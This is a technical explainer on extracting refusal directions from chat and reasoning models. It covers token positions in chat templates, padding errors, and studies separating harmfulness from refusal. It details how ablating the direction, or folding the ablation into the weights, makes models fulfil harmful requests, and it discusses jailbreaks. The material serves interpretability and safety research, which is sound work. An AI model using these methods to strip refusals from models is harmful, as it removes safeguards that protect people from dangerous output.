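# Where to read activations when extracting refusal directions from chat and reasoning models

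## Refusal directions and why they depend on a token position

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, mostly for help with something dangerous or illegal. A refusal direction is a vector in a model's activation space that is associated with refusing. Removing it from the model's activations makes the model refuse less often, and adding it makes the model refuse more often. To find the vector, researchers run the model on two groups of inputs, together called the contrast set, average the activations over each group, and subtract one average from the other. The two groups might be harmful and harmless requests, or requests that the model refused and requests that it answered.

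The result of the subtraction depends on the token position and layer, because a model has a separate activation for each token at each layer and the averages differ between them. In the chat models of 2024, the obvious choice was the last few tokens before the answer. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before answering, which puts far more text between the request and the answer, so it is much less obvious where to read the activations.

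### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. They first convert each token into a vector, typically of several thousand numbers. Each layer then adds to that vector and passes the sum to the next layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The usual notation for an activation in the residual stream is $x_i^{(l)}$, where $l$ is the layer and $i$ is the token position.

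Each layer makes two additions. An attention component brings in information from other positions, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, works on each position by itself:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention at position $i$ can draw only on positions 1 to $i$, so the activation at the third word of a request does not depend on the tenth. After the top layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each token it writes adds a column of activations.

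Llama-3 8B, a chat model, has 32 layers, so a 50-token prompt gives 1,600 places to read an activation. In a reasoning model of the same depth, a 1,000-token chain of thought would add another 32,000.

### Difference in means

The standard recipe for refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Their contrast set consisted of harmful and harmless instructions. For a given layer and position, they took the mean activation over the harmful prompts, $\mu_i^{(l)}$, and the mean over the harmless prompts, $\nu_i^{(l)}$, and subtracted:

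$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Here $t$ runs over the prompts in each group. The result is one difference in means for every pair of layer and position.

A toy model with two-dimensional activations shows how a refusal direction can depend on token position. Suppose that at the last token before the answer, two harmful prompts give the activations (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two harmless prompts give (0, 2) and (2, 0). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so the difference in means is (3, 4). Suppose that one token earlier, the same harmful prompts give (2, 1) and (4, 1), and the harmless ones give (0, 0) and (2, 2). The means are then (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the difference is (2, 0). The two difference vectors are about 53 degrees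 apart, even though the model and prompts are the same.

A difference in means may have nothing to do with refusal. Two groups of prompts always differ in some way, so subtracting their mean activations always gives some vector. That vector counts as a "refusal direction" only if intervening on it changes how often the model refuses.

### Removing a direction and adding it

The two interventions in general use are directional ablation and activation addition. Ablation removes the component of an activation that lies along the direction. With $\hat{r}$ for the vector $r$ scaled to length 1, the formula is

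$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

Arditi and colleagues applied this at every layer and at every token position, so that the model could not represent the direction anywhere in its residual stream. Activation addition is more local in depth. It adds the vector at the one layer from which it came, though again at all token positions:

$$x^{(l)\prime} = x^{(l)} + r^{(l)}$$

Some later work, such as *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026), multiplies the added vector by a factor $\alpha$. The size of $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets whether the push is toward or away from refusal. Ablation uses only the direction of $r$, while addition also depends on its length.

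In the toy model, $\hat{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8). Ablation takes both the harmful mean (4, 5) and the harmless mean (1, 1) to (0.16, −0.12). The means must end up at the same point because they differ only by $r$, which ablation removes. Addition moves the harmless mean (1, 1) to the harmful mean (4, 5). But both results hold only at the token position where the vector was read. Ablating the vector from the earlier token instead moves the means at the last token to (0, 5) and (0, 1), which leaves 4 of the original 5 units of distance between them. An experimenter who then saw the model keep refusing might conclude that no single direction carries refusal in this model, even though a better direction was available one token later.

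Where to read activations is therefore a separate choice from where to intervene. Researchers read activations at one token position, or average them over a few, and then apply the resulting vector everywhere.

### The 2024 result

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-source chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then selected one vector using a validation set of another 32 of each. The harmful instructions came from existing safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The researchers filtered the sets so that no instruction used for extraction or validation appeared in the evaluation.

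"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested the refusal direction by ablating it and by adding it. The ablation test used the 100 harmful instructions of JailbreakBench, which span ten categories of harm. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, but with the direction ablated, they refused less often and produced unsafe answers. The addition test used 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, which the models ordinarily answered but refused when the vector was added. The paper scored refusals by searching each output for stock phrases of apology or inability, and used a separate classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, to judge whether the ablated models' output was unsafe. It concluded from the two tests that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

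The ablation can also be built into a model's weights, which is mathematically equivalent to ablating the activations. Doing this lowered scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by less than 1% on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, where every model did somewhat worse.

The effect of the ablation varied across models and system prompts, however. On a second benchmark, HarmBench, it raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 7B fulfilled from 7.0% to 79.2%. After ablation, Llama-2 7B fulfilled 22.6% with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message) and 79.9% without it. So even among chat models, the measured strength of a refusal direction could depend heavily on the surrounding text. This matters for any later claim that reasoning models fall short of chat models, because there is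 no single chat-model result to compare them with.

Arditi and colleagues described their work as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how best to extract the direction. They also left open what the direction means, since it could represent something like "harm" or "danger" just as well as refusal.

### Why that study read just before the answer

A chat template wraps every user message in fixed text and special tokens that mark who is speaking and where each turn ends. Post-instruction tokens are the template tokens between the user's message and the first token of the model's output. Their number and identity vary between model families. Arditi and colleagues took all their candidate vectors from these positions because they reasoned that the model formulates its response there.

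*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) explains this choice. A chat model without a chain of thought cannot deliberate before starting the answer the user sees, because its first token is already part of that answer. If the answer opens with an apology, whatever separates refusal from compliance must have been present in the activations by the end of the template. (In this literature, "decision" means the point at which the outcome is settled, and need not imply anything like human deliberation.) The post-instruction tokens come after the whole request, so attention lets their activations draw on all of it. These tokens are also the same for every prompt, so a difference between the two means cannot come from a difference in the tokens themselves.

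The end of the prompt seems a very reasonable place to read activations in an unmodified chat model. In each of the five families, refusals tend to open with one or two characteristic tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot", so the probability of those tokens at the start of the output is a fair guide to whether the model will refuse. Arditi and colleagues do record an exception, in which an ablated model opened with a refusal phrase and then complied.

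### What changes in a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought between an opening and a closing thinking token, then writes its answer. The chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens, so the end of the prompt can be far from the answer, and the first generated word no longer indicates whether the model will refuse. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that reasoning models favour openings such as "Okay" and "Alright" on harmful requests whether or not they go on to refuse, and that in both cases the deepest layers suppress the tokens that would begin a refusal.

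Yamaguchi and colleagues write that a reasoning model's decision whether to refuse could occur at the transition from the prompt to the chain of thought, at any point within the chain, or at the transition from the chain to the answer. There is evidence for each possibility.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the activation at the first thinking token whether the model would eventually refuse. Across four open-weight reasoning models, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused case scores above a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The word at that position predicted almost nothing by itself. When they moved the probes back through the prompt, their predictions were weak over most of its length and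 improved sharply near the end.

A prediction made at the end of the prompt can usually be right even if the model's decision is sometimes still open at that point. Yamaguchi and colleagues took 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, had each of four models write five chains of thought per prompt, and sampled five answers from each chain. If the prompt alone fixed the outcome, it should not matter which chain the answers followed. But in all four models, outcomes varied markedly less once the chain was fixed, and for some prompts one chain led reliably to refusal and another reliably to compliance. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, also appear in the study by Ri and colleagues, so the choice of models cannot fully explain why the two studies' results differ. More likely, most outcomes are already fixed by the end of the prompt, and a minority depend on the chain of thought.

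*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) used a probe to estimate the probability of refusal throughout the prompt and chain of thought. In reasoning models with poor safety scores, the estimate rose, stayed high for most of the chain, and then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models had little or no such drop. Readings from the middle and end of the chain could therefore give quite different estimates of refusal for the same response.

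Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablating a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four of their reasoning models, but less reliably than in chat models. Ablation also typically lowered scores on benign reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30% in relative terms. When a refusal direction works less well in a reasoning model, the model itself may have changed, or the activations may have been read at the wrong token position.

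If the reading was misplaced, some other token position should restore the full effect, but no position should if training on chains of thought has spread refusal over many directions or moved part of it into the written text. The comparison with the 2024 study cannot decide between these explanations as it stands, because the studies differ in method as well as in the type of model. Yamaguchi and colleagues contrasted refused prompts with answered ones, while the earlier study contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones. They also averaged activations over all the end-of-prompt tokens instead of picking the best one. When they tried averaging over the chain of thought instead, the position clearly mattered. The resulting direction worked far better than the end-of-prompt direction in one model and somewhat worse in the other three.

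The way a direction is tested can also produce a weak result. In the one reasoning model that Yang and colleagues studied, a direction read at the end of the prompt reversed only a minority of refusals when the original chain of thought stayed in place, but nearly all of them when the model wrote a new chain under the intervention. The model and the reading position were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the testing method.

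## The candidate positions in real chat templates

Researchers usually specify a token position by counting back from the end of the prompt. Position −1 is the last token before the model starts writing, and −2 is the one before that. Arditi and colleagues selected −1 for nine of their 13 chat models, −5 for three and −2 for one. The token at a given position depends on the model's chat template, so −5 can be a special token, a newline or a word that the user typed.

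The last user token is the final token of the user's message. Many templates follow it with a turn delimiter, a special token that marks the end of a speaker's message, and then with role tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's turn. In a reasoning model, the chain of thought comes next, with one thinking token to open it and another to close it, followed by the first answer token. Templates differ in which of these tokens they include and in how many they supply before the model starts generating.

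### Llama-3

According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a Llama-3 prompt always ends with the user's message followed by an assistant header. Five post-instruction tokens follow the last user token: the turn delimiter, a token that opens the header, the word "assistant", a token that closes the header, and a blank line (two newline characters, counted here as one token). Position −5 is therefore the turn delimiter, where Arditi and colleagues read the direction for both of their Llama-3 models.

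The blank line is easy to lose because it is invisible in a printout. If a script trims trailing whitespace from the prompt, only four template tokens remain and position −5 becomes the last user token. Forgetting to enable the assistant header, an option in much templating software, shifts the count further.

*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for choosing refusal directions automatically, took candidates from positions −5 to −1 in every model. Its eight main test models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The Gemma and Qwen chat templates that Arditi and colleagues list have five tokens after the user's message, so in templates like these the range covers exactly the template ending. With a shorter ending, the range would include part of the message.

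### Qwen3, with thinking on and off

Qwen3 is a family of reasoning models from Alibaba that lets the user switch thinking off. With thinking on, five tokens again follow the user's message: the turn delimiter at −5, a newline, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the word "assistant" and another newline. The model then writes the opening thinking token itself.

With thinking off, the template adds an empty thinking block. The code in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) shows that the block consists of the opening thinking token, a blank line, the closing thinking token and another blank line. These four tokens shift every earlier token back four places, so the turn delimiter moves from −5 to −9 and the newline after "assistant" moves from −1 to −5.

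The two prompts are identical up to that newline, and tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the activation at −5 with thinking off is the same as the activation at −1 with thinking on, apart from rounding. An experimenter who read −5 in both modes would compare a newline with a turn delimiter, and could easily mistake the effect of moving four tokens for an effect of thinking.

This count assumes that each thinking tag is a single token. The closing tag must be a single token in a later release, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, because the sample code in Qwen's model card finds the end of the chain of thought by looking for one token number, 151668. A reader's comment under the Hugging Face article suggests instead that the tags are ordinary text, which the tokenizer would probably split into pieces.

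According to the same card, the template changed in Thinking-2507 and now writes the opening thinking token, so the model's output contains only the closing one. The template of QwQ, an earlier reasoning model from the same developer, also wrote this token, followed by a newline, after the assistant line. QwQ's prompt therefore has seven post-instruction tokens, and position −5 is the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

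The documentation for vLLM, a program that runs language models, instead dates the change to Qwen3.5 and describes models up to the 2507 release as writing the opening token themselves. Qwen's own model card shows that this is wrong for Thinking-2507. Since the version number doesn't reliably indicate the template, it is better to print the token IDs of a finished prompt and check them.

### DeepSeek-R1-Distill

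The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its much larger R1 model. In their template, a single token marking the assistant's turn directly follows the user's message, with no turn delimiter between them. The updated version of the template then adds the opening thinking token and a newline. This makes three post-instruction tokens, so position −4 is the last token of the user's message and −5 is the token before it.

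DeepSeek changed this template after release. The earlier version ended at the assistant marker, so it had just one post-instruction token. In *Update tokenizer_config.json*, the user erichartford asked Neural Magic, which publishes compressed copies of open models, to go back to DeepSeek's official template for the 70B Llama distill. He wrote that without the opening thinking token in the prompt, the model often skipped thinking or mixed its thoughts into the answer. Neural Magic replied that it had copied the model on release day and missed a later update. In a separate discussion about the 7B Qwen distill, also titled *Update tokenizer_config.json*, the user robinxw complained that adding the thinking token to the template makes it disappear from the response.

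Two copies of a distill can therefore have the same weights but different prompt endings. In the older version, −1 is the assistant marker and −2 is the last user token. If a paper reports only the model's name and position −1, readers can't tell which token that is.

The activation at the opening thinking token is the same whether the template or the model wrote it, because the same tokens in the same order give the same activations. However, the model sometimes omits this token, whereas a template always includes it. An experimenter who reads "one token after the prompt" in the older version will therefore get the opening thinking token for most prompts and possibly something else for the rest.

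The prompt for DeepSeek's later V3.1 model ends with an opening thinking token when thinking is on and a lone closing thinking token when it is off, so position −1 holds a different token in each mode.

### gpt-oss

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models label each part of the output with a word instead of using thinking tags. In the outputs that Yamaguchi and colleagues print for GPT-OSS-20B, the chain of thought is labeled "analysis" and the answer is labeled "final". Each label follows markers that open a new assistant message.

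These printed outputs start at the marker that opens the assistant's message, so they do not show which tokens come from the template and which from the model. Most likely the template supplies a turn delimiter, the message opener and the word "assistant", and the model writes everything from the label onward. That would make three post-instruction tokens and put position −5 inside the user's message, as in the updated DeepSeek distills. This is worth checking before extracting a direction from gpt-oss.

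### What −1 and −5 mean in each template

The table lists the tokens at the end of each prompt, counting each blank line as one token. "User text" means a token in the user's message that comes before the message's last token.

| Position | Llama-3 | Qwen3, thinking on | Qwen3, thinking off | QwQ | R1-Distill, at release | R1-Distill, updated | gpt-oss (probable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
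| −9 | user text | user text | turn delimiter | user text | user text | user text | user text |
| −8 | user text | user text | newline | last user token | user text | user text | user text |
| −7 | user text | user text | turn opener | turn delimiter | user text | user text | user text |
| −6 | last user token | last user token | "assistant" | newline | user text | user text | user text |
| **−5** | **turn delimiter** | **turn delimiter** | **newline** | **turn opener** | **user text** | **user text** | **user text** |
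| −4 | header opener | newline | opening thinking token | "assistant" | user text | last user token | last user token |
| −3 | "assistant" | turn opener | blank line | newline | user text | assistant marker | turn delimiter |
| −2 | header closer | "assistant" | closing thinking token | opening thinking token | last user token | opening thinking token | message opener |
| **−1** | **blank line** | **newline** | **blank line** | **newline** | **assistant marker** | **newline** | **"assistant"** |
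| Model writes next | first answer token | opening thinking token | first answer token | chain of thought | opening thinking token | chain of thought | label for the chain of thought |

Position −5 is the turn delimiter in only two of the seven columns. Position −1 is always a template token. Right after it, Llama-3 and Qwen3 with thinking off start the answer, but in the other columns the model writes a chain of thought first.

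Averaging over all the post-instruction tokens, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did, excludes the user's words in any template. But the average covers five tokens in Qwen3-8B and either one or three in the DeepSeek distills. When it covers three, one of them is the opening thinking token.

### Positions after the prompt

Chains of thought vary in length, so the closing thinking token has no fixed index. Software has to search for it, and sometimes it is missing. Yamaguchi and colleagues limited output length, and even without any intervention, between 0.3% and 2.4% of generations failed to finish on a set of prompts that all four of their models refused. According to the vLLM documentation, Qwen3.5 models can also start a tool call inside a thinking block without closing the block first.

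Programs handle a missing closing token differently. The sample code on Qwen's model card treats the entire output as the answer, whereas vLLM's code, when thinking is on, treats it all as reasoning unless it finds a tool call. An experimenter who uses either one to separate the chain of thought from the answer could average over the wrong text when a response is unfinished.

The sample code on Qwen's model card strips newlines from the start of the answer, which suggests that the first answer token, right after the closing tag, is often whitespace. In gpt-oss, a group of markers and the label "final" separate the chain of thought from the answer, so there is no single closing token to read.

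Templates can also delete the chain of thought. The Qwen3 template keeps thinking only in replies after the latest user message, and Hugging Face describes older templates as discarding more. To read activations inside a chain of thought, researchers often run the finished text through the model a second time. Appending the original generated tokens to the prompt is safer than reapplying the template, which may delete the chain of thought.

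### Padding and batches

Researchers often run prompts in batches to save time. The prompts in a batch have to be the same length, so the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If a batch contains a 20-token prompt and a 14-token prompt, the shorter one needs six padding tokens, which can go before or after the prompt.

With right padding, the six padding tokens fill positions −1 to −6 of the shorter prompt, and its real last token is at −7. That token's activations are still correct, because attention doesn't reach later positions, but a fixed index of −1 or −5 reads padding. With left padding, the real prompt still ends at −1, so indices counted from the end keep their meaning. However, the padding now comes before the real tokens, so an attention mask has to exclude it. Indices counted from the start also shift by six, which puts the third token of the shorter prompt in column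 nine.

Llama 3.1 has a special padding token, whose name refers to right padding. The original Llama 3's special tokens don't include one, so an experimenter has to reuse another token. If that token is the turn delimiter, a search for the last turn delimiter in a right-padded batch will find padding.

In *Refusal as a Single Direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat*, the blogger ivanc987 tested how much left padding changes the extracted directions. He extracted them from the final token of each prompt twice, once in left-padded batches and once with the prompts run one at a time, and computed the cosine similarity between the two results at each layer. The similarity was above 0.95 in layers 1 to 6, between 0.69 and 0.81 in layers 7 to 10, and above 0.99 in layers 16 to 22. Padding should have no effect, so a similarity of 0.69, which is an angle of about 46 degrees, is a large error.

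If the padding had had no effect, the two methods would have agreed at every layer, apart from rounding. The dip suggests that some padding affected the computation, although the post attributes it to noise and doesn't trace the cause. The padding did little harm here because the most effective directions came from layers 14 to 16, where the similarity was at least 0.977. A direction taken from layer 8 would have been noticeably different. At their best settings, the one-at-a-time direction gave a mean compliance score of 0.912 and the batched direction 0.896, as rated by another language model. This was an informal test of one small model, so it doesn't show that padding is harmless elsewhere.

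### Why a shared token cancels out

Template tokens are the same in every prompt, so they drop out of the difference in means. To see why, split the activation at position $i$ into the token's embedding, which is its starting vector, and $c_i^{(l)}(t)$, which is everything that the model has added for prompt $t$ by layer $l$:

$$x_i^{(l)}(t) = \mathrm{Embed}(t_i) + c_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Taking the mean over each group and subtracting gives

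$$r_i^{(l)} = \Big(\overline{\mathrm{Embed}}_{\text{harmful}} - \overline{\mathrm{Embed}}_{\text{harmless}}\Big) + \Big(\bar{c}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{c}_{\text{harmless}}\Big)$$

If $t_i$ is the same token in every prompt, the first bracket is exactly zero, and the second can be nonzero only because attention has brought in information from earlier in the prompt. Before the first layer nothing has been added, so the whole difference is zero. ivanc987's table leaves out layer 0 because the calculation gave no valid number there. The probable reason is that the cosine similarity of a zero vector is undefined.

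The choice of template token still matters after the cancellation. A newline and a turn delimiter can draw on the earlier text in different ways, so their second brackets can differ. Differences in topic between the two groups can also remain, since attention can carry them forward. Siu and colleagues claim only that post-instruction tokens help to minimise this kind of information.

ivanc987 tested how much topic matters at the final token. One contrast set paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one that was as similar as possible, and the other used unrelated harmless prompts. At layer 14, with ablation at normal strength, the mean compliance score was 0.894 for the matched set and 0.896 for the unrelated one, while the coherence of the answers fell slightly, from 0.968 to 0.948. In this model, at least, topic differences did little damage to a direction read at a template token.

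At a position inside the user's message, the first bracket is generally not zero. It is the average harmful word minus the average harmless word at that position, a difference that exists before the model has processed anything. Even punctuation can contribute. Arditi and colleagues print five random instructions from each of their training groups, and three of the harmless ones end in a punctuation mark, compared with one of the harmful ones. Ten examples are too few to establish a pattern, but if the full sets differed in the same way, a direction read at the last user token would partly separate sentences that end in a full stop or question mark from sentences that don't.

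The same problem arises inside a chain of thought, where the tenth token is a different word in different responses. Averaging over the whole chain reduces the effect of any single word. The first bracket then becomes the difference in overall word use between the two groups, which may well be large if chains that end in refusal mention laws and policies more often than chains that end in an answer.

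## What the mean difference measures at each position

The difference in means can point in different directions at the last user token and the last template token, even though both can draw on the whole request. The model uses the activation at each position to determine how much attention to pay to each earlier token, so attention to the parts of the request can differ between a user's word and a template newline. The template token also comes later, so it can draw on results the model computed at the last user token.

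The two positions also differ in what comes next. After the last user token, most templates supply the same token whatever the user asked, so predicting it doesn't require determining whether to refuse. After the last template token, a chat model has to start its answer. It is therefore plausible that the first position mainly carries information about the request, such as its harmfulness, and the second mainly carries information about the response.

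### Harmfulness and refusal in three chat models

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the two positions in three chat models. They first removed the post-instruction tokens, so that the model began its response straight after the user's last word. All three models then refused fewer of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a safety benchmark.

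| Model | Refusal rate with post-instruction tokens | Refusal rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The template contributes to refusal, but most refusals remained without it. Some of the drop may also come from the scoring, which counted a response as a refusal only if it contained a stock refusal phrase. A model that continued writing the user's message would have counted as not refusing. But the two Llama-2 responses printed in the paper do begin to comply.

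Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so ordinary prompts can't show which of the two properties an activation reflects. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions that contain words like "kill". At each layer and position, the researchers computed the mean activation for ordinary refused harmful requests and for ordinary answered harmless ones. They then scored each exception by which mean it resembled more:

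$$s = \cos(x, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(x, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

At the last user token, harmful requests that the model answered had positive scores on average, and harmless requests that it refused had negative ones, so the activations grouped by harmfulness. At the last template token, the signs reversed and the activations grouped by refusal. This happened in all three models, although in Llama-2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers.

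The answered harmful prompts differed between the two positions. For the last user token, they were prompts answered without the template, which were easier to find. This weakens the comparison somewhat, but it doesn't explain why the refused harmless requests also switched sides, since the paper describes only one set of those for each model.

The researchers also scored the tokens from just before the last user token to the end of the template, averaging over layers 9 to 20. Both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in all three models only at the last user token. So we can't assume the result holds even one token later, at the turn delimiter, where Arditi and colleagues read the direction for their Llama-3 models.

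Zhao and colleagues subtracted the mean activation for answered harmless requests from the mean for refused harmful ones at each position. They call the vector from the last user token the "harmfulness direction" and the one from the last template token the "refusal direction". Both vectors came largely from the same prompts, so the names reflect an interpretation of the two positions rather than different contrast sets. The rest of this report uses "user-token direction" and "prompt-end direction" instead.

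On Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged about 0.1, an angle of roughly 84 degrees. For comparison, the activations of new refused requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the prompt-end direction, and those of answered requests averaged −0.14. The comparison is imperfect because these figures are between activations and a direction, not between two directions. Two random vectors in Llama-2 7B's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the two directions are not wholly unrelated.

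Adding the user-token direction to harmless requests in Llama-3 produced a refusal rate of 94% at its best layer, and adding the prompt-end direction produced 100%. The user-token direction was much less effective in Llama-2 and Qwen2. An experimenter who tested only addition on Llama-3 would have accepted either vector as a refusal direction.

Two directions can have a low cosine similarity and still produce similar effects. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, pushed the activations of Qwen3-1.7B along two directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.25. A large enough push along either one made the model open with a typical refusal phrase on nearly every question tested. Showing that the user-token and prompt-end directions represent different things therefore requires a test in which they have different effects.

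### The reply-inversion test

Adding a harmfulness vector and adding a refusal vector normally have the same visible result, because a model that treats a request as more harmful will also refuse it more often. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request, asking the model whether the request could cause harm and telling it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A harmfulness vector should push the answer toward "Certainly", and a refusal vector should push it toward "No".

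| Request | Intervention | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | add the user-token direction | "No" | shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | add the prompt-end direction | "No" | mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | subtract the user-token direction | "Certainly" | shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | subtract the prompt-end direction | "Certainly" | mostly stays "Certainly" |

These results are for Qwen2, but the researchers report similar patterns for other models and other wordings of the question. They had to adapt the wording to each model because small models sometimes responded to the original request instead of the question.

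The two interventions also covered different tokens. The researchers added the user-token direction only to the tokens before the appended question, so that it would affect only how the model processed the request. They added the prompt-end direction to every input token, including the question and the template, because it had almost no effect when restricted to the earlier tokens. The opposite answers in the table could therefore be partly due to where the vectors were added, since adding a refusal direction to the question itself pushes the model more directly toward answering "No".

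Applying both vectors only to the tokens before the question gives a fairer comparison. Even then, the user-token direction changes the model's answer, while the prompt-end direction barely does. Another experiment kept the intervention fixed and varied only where the direction was read. In both Qwen2 and Llama-3, the direction from the last user token did the most to make the model call harmless requests harmful. This is probably the paper's best evidence that position affects what a difference in means represents.

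### What the template tokens carry

*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined which earlier tokens the last template token attends to. The researchers tested six chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length. When the request was harmful, the last token's attention tended to shift from the user's words toward the rest of the template. One attention head in Llama-3 8B focused on the word "tea" in a harmless request and on the template word "assistant" in a harmful one.

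Attention weights alone don't show which information affects the outcome. To test this, the researchers also intervened while a model processed a harmful request, replacing the information that attention could copy from one region with the corresponding information from the paired harmless request. The region was either the user's words or the template tokens before the last one. They estimated whether the model would comply by projecting the final activation onto a difference in means between harmless and harmful requests.

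Swapping the template's information in a few attention heads moved this estimate far toward compliance. Doing the same with the information from the user's words had little effect, and in most models a large gap remained even when the swap covered many heads. The user's words still matter because the template tokens get their information from them, but when the model computes the last token, it seems to rely mostly on information already in the template tokens.

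Leong and colleagues then tracked this information through Llama-3 8B during jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. At each of the five template positions, they measured how far the activations lay toward the harmful mean. When a jailbreak failed, this measure started low at the last few positions and rose sharply in the middle layers, but it rose only modestly when a jailbreak succeeded.

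They describe the quantity as harmfulness, but refusal fits the result at least as well, because the underlying request was harmful in both cases and the obvious difference was whether the model refused it. Zhao and colleagues make this objection to earlier work that found activations for jailbreak prompts close to those for harmless prompts at the end of the template. The two groups might be close only because the model answers both. In their own measurements at the last user token, many successful jailbreak prompts still scored as harmful, although some that relied on persuasion did not.

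Activations at the end of the template probably also represent harmfulness to some degree. Leong and colleagues used a middle-layer vector from the last template token to classify the first 50 tokens of the model's responses. It distinguished harmful responses from harmless ones fairly accurately, even though the harmful ones came from successful jailbreaks, in which the model did not refuse. A vector that represented only refusal should have had trouble doing this.

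*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a similar safety signal at the assistant header tokens in other model families, including DeepSeek and gpt-oss. The signal also appears when the header is inserted partway through a response, and it separates harmful from harmless text more cleanly there than at the end of the prompt. The amount of information a template token carries can therefore depend on how much text comes before it.

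### A two-factor illustration

A small model shows how position and contrast set each affect the result. It is an illustration and has not been fitted to data. Suppose that at some layer, the activation at position $i$ for prompt $t$ is

$$x_i(t) = a_i\,h(t)\,u + b_i\,q(t)\,v$$

Here $h(t)$ is 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and $q(t)$ is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. The perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$ represent harmfulness and refusal. The numbers $a_i$ and $b_i$ set how strongly each factor appears at position $i$.

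In a harmful/harmless contrast set, $h$ is 1 for every prompt in one group and 0 for every prompt in the other, so harmfulness contributes $a_i u$ to the difference in means. The mean of $q$ in each group is the share of its prompts that the model refuses. Writing $\rho$ for that share gives

$$r_i = a_i\,u + b_i\,(\rho_{\text{harmful}} - \rho_{\text{harmless}})\,v$$

In a refused/answered contrast set, $q$ is fixed within each group and the mix of harmful and harmless prompts can vary. Writing $\eta$ for the share of harmful prompts in each group gives

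$$r_i = a_i\,(\eta_{\text{refused}} - \eta_{\text{answered}})\,u + b_i\,v$$

If the model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one, both brackets equal 1, and the two contrast sets give the same vector, $a_i u + b_i v$. Now let $(a, b)$ be (0.9, 0.1) at the last user token and (0.2, 0.9) at the end of the template. The cosine similarity between the directions at the two positions is

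$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.9}{\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.1^2}\,\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.9^2}} = \frac{0.27}{0.835} \approx 0.32$$

This is an angle of about 71 degrees. The prompts and the two underlying factors are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the position alone.

To see the effect of the contrast set, suppose the model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts and 20 of 100 harmless ones, which makes both brackets 0.6. The table gives the difference in means as (harmfulness, refusal) for several contrast sets.

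| Contrast set | Last user token | End of template | Cosine similarity between positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either contrast set, no exceptions | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.32 |
| Harmful minus harmless, with exceptions | (0.9, 0.06) | (0.2, 0.54) | 0.41 |
| Refused minus answered, with exceptions | (0.54, 0.1) | (0.12, 0.9) | 0.31 |
| Refused minus answered, harmful prompts only | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.9) | 1 |
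| Harmful minus harmless, refused prompts only | (0.9, 0) | (0.2, 0) | 1 |

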